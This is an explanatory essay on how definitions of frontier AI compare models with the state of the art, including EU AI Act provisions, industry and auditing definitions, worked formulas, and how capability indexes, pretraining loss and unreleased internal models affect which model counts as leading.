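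A bank that assesses loan applications with a general-purpose model will have to meet the Act's rules for high-risk systems from December 2027, including rules on accuracy and human oversight. It can't do that without knowing something about the model. Article 53 therefore requires the model's provider to give downstream developers enough information to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet their own duties. Annex XII to the Act sets the minimum, which includes:

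- the tasks the model is meant for and the uses its provider accepts;
- its architecture, number of parameters and licence;
- the format and maximum length of its inputs and outputs;
- the tools and instructions that a developer needs to build it into a product;
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the provider selected it.

The list doesn't include the training data itself or test results for a particular use such as lending, so the bank still has to run its own tests. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and basic documentation, are exempt from the duty to provide the listed information. The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. Many widely adapted models can use this exemption, so their downstream developers have to rely on whatever the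 provider has published.

A downstream developer can also become the provider of a new model if its changes significantly affect the original model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the European Commission's threshold, the modification must use more than one-third of the compute used to train the original. If the developer doesn't know that amount and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others, according to Freshfields.

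For Llama 3.1 405B, the threshold of one-third of the training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes it on 100,000 old letters of 1,000 tokens each, or 100 million tokens. By the standard estimate, that takes 6 × 405 billion parameters × 100 million tokens, or about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. To become a provider, the hospital would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens. This is consistent with the Commission's expectation that modifiers will become providers only in exceptional cases.

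Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that a developer that does cross the threshold has duties only for its modification. The threshold doesn't apply to the original provider, whose later training counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, no matter how much compute it uses.

The compute threshold spares thousands of small developers from paperwork about a model they didn't train. But compute is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. BitFit altered less than a thousandth of RoBERTa's parameters and still reduced shared failures about as much as full fine-tuning. A modification that uses little compute could also make a model less safe, and the developer who made it would usually remain below the threshold, although any duties that apply to the developer's product would still hold.

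### Wide use without frontier capability

The most capable model is often a poor choice for a product. Sorting complaints, for example, doesn't require the ability to solve research problems in mathematics. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 needs about one-fiftieth as much computation per token as the 405-billion-parameter version. It takes up about 16 gigabytes instead of 810, so it can run on a single good graphics card. A company whose product already works also has a reason to keep its old model, because replacing it means another round of tests.

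Downloads of open models reflect these advantages. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. In February 2026, six small Qwen models were downloaded 32.9 million times, slightly more than all models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI and the chip company Nvidia. The analyst firm theCUBE Research estimates that Qwen had about 55 times as many downloads in 2026 as Moonshot, a Chinese developer better known for very large, powerful models.

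Download counts exaggerate the importance of small and old models. Longpre and colleagues found that automated software repeatedly downloads models from before 2023 without really using them. A company, meanwhile, may download a large model once and serve millions of people with it.

Larger models do better when use is measured by the amount of text processed. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, publishes monthly figures for the ten most-used open models. In January 2026, DeepSeek's models accounted for 31% of the tokens in Lambert and Brand's data from OpenRouter, and those of the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi accounted for 27%. Meta's share had fallen from 37% to zero in a year, although developers were still basing about a tenth of new derivatives on its models. Lambert and Brand argue that even a small lead in performance can bring a large lead in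 adoption, because people tend to choose the best open model by default. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, but the figures suggest that more capable models still attract more use.

A model's capability rank does not determine how many products depend on it. A flaw in a small, cheap model could affect more products than the same flaw in the most capable model, and a regulator that monitored only frontier models could miss it.

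## How definitions word the comparison with existing models

To call a runner one of the fastest in the world, someone has to decide which other runners count, over what distance, and how far behind the winner is still close enough. A definition of frontier AI that compares models with one another involves the same three choices:

- a reference set, which is the group of models it compares a candidate with;
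- a measure, such as one benchmark, a combination of many, or a test of dangerous skills;
- a margin, which is how far a candidate may trail the best model and still count.

Few published definitions settle all three, and wordings that look alike can cover very different numbers of models.

### The published wordings

When OpenAI and three other companies announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, they defined frontier models as those that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Equalling the best existing model was therefore not enough, but the companies named no benchmark for the comparison. They also didn't say whether a model had to pass the test only on release or continuously. If it had to pass continuously, and everyone used the same measure, only one model could qualify at a time. At most one of the four founders could then have met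 the Forum's own membership rule, which required members to develop and deploy frontier models. Testing on release is the more sensible reading, because it lets several companies qualify as they take the lead in turn.

A few months later, the British government used softer wording in its discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks* (2023). The paper covered general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. It left out AlphaFold, the Go-playing program AlphaGo and the image generator DALL·E 3 because they could do a narrower range of tasks.

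The word "today's" could refer to late 2023 or to the day someone applies the definition. On the first reading, the threshold is fixed, and any later model that reaches it permanently counts as a frontier model. On the second, the threshold rises with each better model. The government offered the definition only for the purposes of the summit, so the ambiguity did little harm there.

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 used nearly the same sentence but left out "today's". The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also extends the definition from models to "models or systems". A system is a model plus the software around it, such as a web browser or a program that has the model plan a task and carry out the steps. The British discussion paper had noted that better tools and software can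 cheaply raise a model's abilities without changing the model itself. Since the Seoul wording compares models or systems with "the most advanced models", an old model with good tools might match a newer one that has none.

The 16 original signatories included OpenAI and Google, as well as IBM, Samsung and the South Korean company Naver. Some of them probably didn't have a model that matched the best in the world. The commitments apply only to frontier models and systems, so read literally, a signatory that trailed the leaders was making promises about models it might build later.

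The EU's AI Act applies a similar comparison to a different term, "high-impact capabilities". *Article 3*, as published by the European Commission, defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed" those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". A general-purpose model that has them counts as posing systemic risk. The comparison covers only general-purpose models, so a chess program's skill at chess doesn't raise the threshold. The word "recorded" suggests that someone must have documented the leading models' results, but *Recital 111* calls only for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", without specifying which.

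None of these texts specifies how many models count as "the most advanced models". A candidate might have to match the best model in the group or only the weakest. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's research centre, suggests a way to settle this for Article 3(64). The regulator would pick one borderline model, and any model with at least the same combined benchmark score would have high-impact capabilities. The study's example of a borderline model is OpenAI's GPT-4o.

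Every six months, the regulator would adjust the threshold so that it still separated the weakest of the "most advanced" models from the strongest of the rest. This makes the test workable, but someone still has to decide which models are "most advanced". Hobbhahn and colleagues would have the regulator make that decision on legal, policy and risk grounds.

In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues defined frontier models as being "close to, or exceeding, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models". "Close to" allows a model to fall short of that average but doesn't limit by how much, and they concede in a footnote that calculating the average would take many judgement calls about which tests to include and how to weight them. They also required a frontier model to be novel, which would exclude a near-copy of a leading model however well it performed. The later definitions compared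 here dropped that requirement.

Two newer definitions express the margin as a period of time. For membership, the Frontier Model Forum now requires a general-purpose model to outperform "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison can use a range of ordinary performance benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. The Forum made this definition broader than the current state of the art so that more organisations could contribute to its work.

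In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors inspect the companies that build frontier AI. Their definition covers general-purpose models and systems that are "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art", judged by a wide range of general benchmarks. They based it on capabilities rather than computing power or research spending because capabilities are more directly related to the risks.

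| Wording | Reference set | Measure | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | Most capable existing models, averaged | Not specified | "Close to" the average |
| Forum's founders, July 2023 | Most advanced existing models | Not specified | None; must be better |
| British government, 2023 | "Today's" most advanced models | Not specified | None; must at least match |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Most advanced models | Not specified | None; must at least match |
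| EU AI Act, Article 3(64) | Most advanced general-purpose models | Recorded capabilities | None; must at least match |
| Frontier Model Forum, current | Other models widely deployed for at least 12 months | Performance benchmarks or high-risk assessments | Newer models don't count against the candidate |
| Brundage and colleagues, 2026 | The state of the art | Broad suite of general benchmarks | One year |

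Some definitions are even looser. Schuett quotes a 2024 paper by Phuong and colleagues that calls frontier models "the leading edge of general-purpose AI models". This wording limits the comparison to general-purpose models but otherwise leaves the three choices open.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* counts models at the frontier of "general-purpose or specialized domains" as frontier AI, along with agents and robots built on them. Each domain then has its own set of models for comparison, so the best protein model could qualify alongside the best language model. Whether a model qualifies also depends on its tools, permissions and operating environment, which its users can change.

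### The tests as formulas

Suppose that everyone agrees on how to give each model a single score, which is a large assumption. The remaining differences between the wordings then fit into three short formulas. Let C(m) be the score of model m, and let F(t) be the best score in the reference set at time t. If the reference set contains every model released by that date, including m, the tests are:

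- strict test ("exceed"): C(m) > the best score of any other model
- matching test ("match or exceed"): C(m) ≥ F(t)
- year's allowance ("no more than a year behind"): C(m) ≥ F(t − 12 months)

On exact scores, "match or exceed" differs from "exceed" only when models tie, though it sounds much more generous. No model can score higher than F(t), the highest score of all, so only the best model or joint best models pass the matching test. If two models share the top score, both pass that test, but neither exceeds the other, so under the strict test no model would count as frontier. Real scores are imprecise, though, and a regulator would probably treat nearly equal scores as a match, which adds a small margin not stated in the definition.

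In an invented example, five models have come out by month 24:

| Model | Release month | Score | Strict test | Matching test | Year's allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 100 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| B | 12 | 112 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| C | 18 | 120 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| D | 24 | 130 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| E | 24 | 118 | Fails | Fails | Passes |

D passes the strict test because the best of the other models, C, scores 120. F(24) is 130, which only D reaches. With the year's allowance, the threshold is the best score at month 12, when A and B were the only models. That was B's 112, and every model except A reaches it. E scores above this threshold even though it has never been the best model and was weaker than C on the day of its release.

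The Forum's current wording selects the same four models by a slightly different route. As a formula, it is

C(m) > the best score of any other model widely deployed for at least 12 months

Assume all five models went into wide use on release. At month 24, A and B have been in use for at least 12 months, so C, D and E each have to outperform both, and they do. A has to outperform B and fails. B has to outperform only A, because the Forum compares a model with "all other models". Without the word "other", B would have to beat its own score and could never pass.

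Brundage and colleagues describe their definition as similar to the Forum's and call the inclusion of systems the main difference. Smaller differences could also change which models qualify. Suppose a sixth model came out at month 24 with a score of 112, the same as B's. It would qualify under the year's allowance but fail the Forum's test because it doesn't outperform B. B would still pass the Forum's test, so two equally capable models would be classified differently.

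Deployment could matter too. If B's developer had used B only internally until month 18, B wouldn't count under the Forum's test at month 24, and A would pass because there would be no other model to outperform. The auditing paper's wording doesn't mention deployment, so B could still count towards the state of the art from month 12 and prevent A from qualifying.

The definitions also use different measures. A model that scored only 105 overall but was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software might qualify under the Forum's wording, where assessments of high-risk capabilities count, but it would not under a test based only on general benchmarks. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves out such models, and suggest that auditors could add separate thresholds for particular risks.

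### What a year's allowance permits

A one-year margin can correspond to a large or small gap in capability. In the example, the best model scores 130 and the bar is 112, a gap of 18 points. If D had scored 180, the gap would have been 68 points and B would still have passed. If nobody improved on D for a year, F(t − 12 months) would reach 130 by month 36, and the one-year margin would give the same result as the matching test. Brundage and colleagues recognise this weakness, noting that a slowdown in scores would leave very few systems in scope and a speed-up would leave many.

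The result can also depend on when another developer released a model. If B had come out at month 13 instead of month 12, the best score at month 12 would have been A's 100. A would then have passed at month 24 despite being 30 points behind D. The Forum's test would also have included A, because no other model would have been in use for a full year.

A margin in points would avoid both problems. With a margin of 10 points, a model would need to score at least 120 at month 24, so C and D would pass and B and E would fail. But a fixed margin makes sense only if ten points represent the same difference in capability at every level of the scale.

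The average used by Shevlane and colleagues depends on which models are counted as the most capable. If these are C and D, the average is 125, which puts E 7 points below it and B 13 points below. Adding E lowers the average to about 123. Whether E and B are frontier models then depends on how near the average a model must be to count as "close to" it and, under this definition, on whether they are different enough from the other models.

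When Meta called Llama 3.1 405B "frontier-level" in July 2024, the model was two points behind the leader on Epoch AI's capability index. It failed the strict test, and it also failed the matching test unless a two-point difference counts as a tie. It passed the test with a one-year allowance, because the only better model was a month old. Meta's description was reasonable only if the definition allows a margin, and the company didn't give a definition.

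Brundage and colleagues defend a time-based margin mainly as a tool for research and policy discussion. It makes clear that a system's actual capabilities matter and that computing power is only a stand-in for them. They accept that a stand-in is often easier to administer and more predictable for companies, which helps explain why regulators prefer one.

### Criticism of the word "frontier"

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* argues that disputes over terms in this field matter because a term can influence policy agendas and how well a law can be enforced. Schuett adopts the term "frontier AI" but notes that Helfrich criticised it in 2024. The main complaints are that the term is vague and promotional, and that the companies it describes got to define it.

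There is good evidence that definitions of frontier AI are vague. Public comments on the definitions in a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mainly showed confusion between frontier AI, foundation models and AGI, although some readers appreciated the detailed terminology. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, finds no single agreed definition. Some of the definitions it lists compare capabilities, some add danger as a criterion, and others use training compute. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues were optimistic that a definition precise enough for regulation was possible, but none of the approaches they considered seemed fully satisfying to them.

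Most of the wordings above are vague, but a definition of the frontier doesn't have to be. If it specifies a reference set, a measure and a margin, it gives a definite answer, as in the five-model example. How much precision a definition needs depends on its use. Brundage and colleagues say that a different threshold wouldn't significantly change their proposal for how audits should work, but a company that could be fined for misjudging its own status needs a much clearer threshold.

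The second complaint is that "frontier AI" is hype. Ravindran and colleagues report the view that the phrase describes something hypothetical and draws attention away from AI's actual harms towards "existential risk", the possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* makes the wider argument but doesn't discuss the word "frontier". Its examples of present harm include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and housing discrimination.

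"Hypothetical" is the wrong word for the comparative definitions. They don't mention human extinction, and there is always a most capable general-purpose model, whatever one believes about future risks. The point about attention is stronger. No definition limited to general-purpose models will cover a face-recognition program that leads to a wrongful arrest, so a government that concentrated on frontier AI could miss the problem. People who find the term useful can accept this. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* recommends "frontier AI" for discussing the most advanced models at a given moment, but adds that AI governance shouldn't focus only on them.

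*Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay on judging the effects of frontier AI in advance, defends such work against critics who say it feeds hype and neglects present harms. It proposes limiting speculation to futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they already know about AI and society. That would rule out the wilder predictions, but it doesn't settle how much attention present harms should get.

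"Frontier" is also a term of praise, which makes it attractive in advertising. It suggests that the most capable model is at the edge of progress, even if a cheaper one would do the job. Ravindran and colleagues, who want India to favour smaller and cheaper systems, argue that the "Frontier of AI" can equally be the smallest model that is good enough. They use the idea of a Pareto frontier, which considers both performance and computation. A model is on this frontier if no other model performs at least as well with less computation, or better with the same amount. In the five-model example, B would be on it if B needed less computation than C, D and E. This is a coherent use of the word, but it defines a different category, which could include very weak models if they needed little enough computation.

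The third complaint, that the industry defined itself, is partly right. Four companies wrote the July 2023 wording as a membership rule for their own association, the Frontier Model Forum. Member firms still fund the Forum, and their representatives sit on its board. The Forum says it doesn't lobby, but a definition can spread without lobbying. The British wording of 2023 refers to capabilities "present in today's most advanced models", which is very close to the companies' phrase, and the Seoul signatories and the EU's lawmakers used similar language. The resemblance doesn't prove that governments copied the companies, and the May 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues had already compared models with "the most capable existing models". But that paper wasn't independent of the industry either, because employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic co-wrote it with academics and researchers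 at non-profits.

The auditing paper is better evidence that the comparison is useful to people outside the companies. None of its authors lists a leading AI developer as an affiliation, yet they chose a test very close to the Forum's. They also used it to argue for inspections by outsiders with access to confidential information, which is more demanding than membership of an association.

The wording a company prefers depends on the consequences of being labeled "frontier". A company that trails the leader will want a generous margin if the label brings prestige or a seat on an industry body, but if it brings audits and fines, the company may prefer the strict test, which would cover only D in the five-model example.

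## How the state of the art is measured

The formulas for "exceed", "match or exceed" and "a year behind" all start from a single score for each model. Testers can't measure that score directly, so they give the model questions and tasks, mark its answers, and decide how to combine the marks. How models rank therefore depends partly on the method of combining marks, just as the winner of a decathlon depends partly on how officials convert times and distances into points.

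### Several abilities, several leaders

Suppose three invented models take two tests:

| Model | Programming | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 60% |
| Q | 80% | 75% |
| R | 75% | 55% |

R scores lower than P and Q on both tests, so it isn't the most advanced model however the scores are compared. P scores higher than Q on programming but lower on biology, so the scores alone can't determine which of the two is more advanced.

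A tester who wants a single winner has to choose weights. If programming counts for a share w of the total and biology for the rest, then

P's total = 90w + 60(1 − w) = 60 + 30w

Q's total = 80w + 75(1 − w) = 75 + 5w

The totals are equal when w = 0.6, so P wins if programming counts for more than 60%. Q wins by 77.5 to 75 if the tests count equally. A software company and a drug company could reasonably choose different weights and name different leaders.

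Real models differ in this way too. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) predicted each model's score on each benchmark from its overall ability, then looked for results that didn't fit. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images as well as text, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different abilities. They also cite Greg Burnham, who found in 2025 that two patterns explained most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first was roughly general ability, and the second, which he called "Claudiness", was strong programming combined with weak vision and mathematics.

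The leading models now have similar overall scores. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174, five points more than Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Models with the same overall score can still differ in what they do well. If the differences from 2025 have persisted, Claude Fable 5.1 would be the better choice for programming and Gemini 4 Argon for work with images.

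### How a capability index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the method of Ho and colleagues, who assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's steepness. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. A benchmark is steep if its tasks are all about equally hard, because a small gain in ability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

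Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties in advance, so the method has to estimate them together. In a simplified case with three models and two tests, both with a steepness of 1:

- Model X scores 50% on the easy test and never takes the hard one.
- Model Y scores 73% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one.
- Model Z scores 50% on the hard test and never takes the easy one.

If the easy test's difficulty is set at 0, X has an ability of 0 and Y has an ability of 1. Y's score of 27% on the hard test puts its ability one unit below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is 2, and Z's ability is also 2. Z is therefore two units ahead of X. The two models can be compared without having taken the same test because Y took both tests.

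Real results never fit together so neatly. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings, after leaving out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Their program starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every steepness at 1. It then predicts the scores and adjusts these values to minimize the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and real scores. A small penalty on large values discourages extreme estimates.

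Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would not change any prediction, so the results determine only the gaps between the numbers. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its steepness at 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ability of 1.81 and OpenAI's GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65.

The public index stretches the scale. Epoch AI's table of scores up to December 2025 lists those two models at exactly 130 and 150, with no range of uncertainty, so these appear to be the index's fixed points. If so, one original unit is worth about 24 index points. OpenAI's o3, with an ability of 2.51, should then score about 147, and the table lists it at 146.8.

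The conversion also shows roughly what a five-point lead means. If Astra scored 50% on a benchmark with a steepness of 1, the formula would predict about 55% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 60% if the benchmark were twice as steep. That is a real advantage, but the weaker model would still do as well or better on many individual tasks.

### What the index gains and what it hides

An index that combines easy and hard tests can compare models released years apart. GPT-2 and GPT-3 would both score about 0% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, even though GPT-3 is much more capable. Easier tests show the difference between them, and results from models evaluated on both easy and hard tests allow the two to be put on the same scale as the latest models.

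The single number also predicts results fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average. Ho and colleagues then compared ability with the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a person would need. They hadn't used task length to calculate ability, yet ability accounted for 85% of the variation in its logarithm. Scores on individual benchmarks accounted for a median of 62%, across the 18 benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison.

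The estimates are uncertain, though, which matters most when comparing the top models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led Epoch AI's December 2025 table with a score of 154.0 and a range of 151.5 to 158.4. Seven other models had ranges that overlapped with Gemini's, including OpenAI's o3-pro, whose central estimate was five points lower.

When two models' ranges overlap, the ranges don't show how likely one model is to be ahead of the other. Epoch AI therefore switched to a Bayesian model in November 2026, a change Barry describes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The Bayesian model uses the data to assign a probability to each of many possible sets of abilities and difficulties. The probability that one AI model is ahead of another is the sum of the probabilities of all the sets in which it is ahead.

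Bogaart and colleagues report that, by this method, Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A regulator applying a test based on the word "exceed" would have to decide how much certainty it requires. If it accepted 72%, it would expect to be wrong more than a quarter of the time. Both figures depend on the formula and the choice of benchmarks being sound.

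The choice of benchmarks is a larger problem because it implicitly determines how much each skill counts. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without changing any model's answers. Epoch AI similarly notes that most of its evidence that progress has sped up comes from programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. A model that leads the index could therefore be second-best at giving advice or editing a novel. The index also leaves out speed and price.

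Some benchmarks are faulty. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, approved one and found three flawed. It could not judge the other four because too little information about them had been published.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the deeper objection that no measure of AI capability has equal steps in the way a thermometer does, where one degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the scale. Each extra index point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor, but the same change in odds could be trivial on one task and transform an industry on another. Lewis accepts that a higher score is still evidence of a better model, so his objection is a serious problem for a margin set in points but only a small one for naming a leader.

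### When a benchmark becomes too easy

MMLU, the broad test of knowledge on which Llama 3.1 405B scored 85%, was once hard for the best models but is now nearly solved, and companies have stopped reporting results on it. Its questions have four options, so random guessing scores 25%. When researchers published the test in 2020, GPT-2 scored 32.4% and GPT-3 led with 43.9%. The newsletter Understanding AI lists later scores of 86.4% for GPT-4, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that hasn't memorized the answer key can't score much above 93%.

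The index formula shows why a benchmark can't identify the leading model once it is saturated, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum. With a steepness of 1, a model whose ability is one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 23 percentage points higher than a model whose ability equals the difficulty. Models four and five units above the difficulty are also one unit apart, but they score 98.2% and 99.3%, a difference of about one point that a few badly written questions could hide.

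Very hard benchmarks have the opposite weakness, because every model scores close to zero. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method exaggerates the difficulty of the newest tests, on which few models have yet done well.

If the two best models pass nearly every task, testers can tell that both are above a certain level but not which is ahead. Testers can write harder tasks, but these become expensive as models improve. Timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would need 3,200 hours of skilled work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is a study of public models by researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It covers abilities useful in AI research, which the rest of its title describes as "getting harder to measure".

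### Tools, prompts and computing time

A model's score depends on the conditions of the test. Testers choose the wording of the prompt, the tools the model may use, and the scaffold, which is the software that lets the model work through a task in steps. For example, a model may run a program, read the error message and try again. A model that can't run code has to find its mistakes by reading the code.

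The amount of computing a model uses to answer, often called inference compute, also affects its results. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they usually do better on hard problems when allowed to write more. Epoch AI's table therefore lists settings along with names, as in "Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64k thinking)", where the model can use about 64,000 tokens for reasoning.

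Repeated attempts can also raise a model's score. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time. If it makes five independent attempts and a checker can recognise a correct answer, its chance of success rises to 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. The model's parameters are the same in both cases, but the second result takes five times as much computation.

Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* deals with this by making two forecasts for each of three benchmarks. The lower forecast assumes that nobody has optimised the agent's scaffold, tools and prompts or given it extra inference compute, and the higher one assumes that somebody has. The Epoch Capabilities Index takes each model's best result across its settings, according to Aigazine, a news site. That rule suits comparisons of what models can do at their best, but it is less helpful to a buyer who can't afford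 the highest setting, because a different model may lead at the settings they can afford.

The rule also can't make all test conditions equal. Epoch AI runs some of the benchmarks itself, using consistent procedures, but takes other results from outside sources that don't generally use the same scaffold for every model. A small lead could be partly due to a developer putting more effort into preparing the test.

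### Why lower loss doesn't always mean a better model

Pretraining loss avoids some of these difficulties. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. The loss is usually the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it one quarter would have a loss of 1.39. Perplexity is e^loss, so the first model would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, and the second would have a perplexity of 4.

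*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should use perplexity to compare their models. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own measurements as a first step. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), they cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of training. Few ordinary benchmarks can distinguish among the oldest of those models and also among the newest.

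But pretraining is only the first stage. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. In that stage a model attempts tasks, such as science problems or programs, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and he replied to Pachocki partly with OpenAI's own models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures, which the table compares with Epoch AI's public scores:

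| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's internal index | Epoch AI's index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 | 128–130, depending on version |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, as one would expect if OpenAI had built all three on the same or a similar pretrained model. Yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the same two scores and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have similar losses, and they score 130, 133 and 140 respectively.

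Anthropic adapted its index from Epoch AI's public index and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the two sets of data, so scores on the two indexes aren't directly comparable. This separation also makes Epoch AI's scores a useful check on Anthropic's, because Anthropic competes with OpenAI. Epoch AI's scores put the four OpenAI models in the same order as Anthropic's do, and the Epoch AI ranges for GPT-4.5 (131.4 to 139.3) and o3 (143.9 to 148.9) don't overlap. o3's lead over GPT-4.5 therefore doesn't come from Anthropic's choice of tests.

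Some of that lead comes from inference compute. o3's public score is from its "high" reasoning setting, and GPT-4.5 doesn't reason at length before it answers. Loss measures how well a model predicts each token, so it doesn't measure what the model could achieve by writing several pages of working first.

A study of open-weight reasoning models suggests that loss can miss much of their improvement. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that the models' index scores rise at a fixed perplexity about half as fast as the best open-weight scores rise overall (uncertainty range 35% to 75%). The result was much the same whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text, but he isn't sure that it holds for closed models.

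Faisal quotes Kaplan's summary that a model's loss usually indicates "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A model that predicts well is likely to have at least a certain level of ability, and later training can add a great deal to it. By that account, GPT-4.5 was the stronger starting point, but o3 was the stronger finished model.

Loss can't yet be used to rank different companies' models. Each company measures it on its own data and in its own units, so OpenAI's 0.876 doesn't show whether GPT-4.5 predicts text better than a Claude model. The companies would need to test their models on the same text, which none of them had used in training.

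Definitions of frontier AI compare capabilities, and people use finished models, so an index of finished models shows which one leads better than pretraining loss does. Loss is more useful as an early sign of which model might lead next. A newly pretrained model with a record low loss may not lead any ranking yet, but it could after a few months of reinforcement learning.

### Models that outsiders can't test

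A public index can rank only the models for which someone has published results. Let F_public be the best score among those models and F_all the best score among all the models that exist. Then

F_all ≥ F_public

because adding models to a group can't lower its highest score. The visible state of the art is therefore a minimum. It equals the real one only if no company holds a stronger model that it hasn't released.

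Companies finish and test models before selling them, so some gap between unreleased and public models is normal. Since September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a record-setting model finished three months before release would, by a rough estimate, be 3.5 points ahead of the public record until it came out. That is more than the difference between GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, so an unreleased model could easily change the order at the top.

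By late 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that they had unreleased internal models. Faisal reports that the lowest point on Anthropic's loss curve is for the most capable system the company uses internally, which it has not released. OpenAI's data also include an internal model, which Cotra and Denain plot separately and leave out of their trend line. So the publicly visible state of the art understated what at least one company had, by that company's own account. The loss curves can't show by how much, because they leave out the effects of later training.

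If a definition of frontier AI includes undeployed models, a company's internal model could raise the threshold without anyone outside the company knowing. The Frontier Model Forum's definition avoids this by counting only deployed models.

Outside evaluators can measure a model that the public can't use if the company gives them access. Epoch AI and METR both tested an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, before its release. Such a test can check a company's claims about its own model if the evaluators get the version that the company's staff use, with the same tools and as much inference compute.

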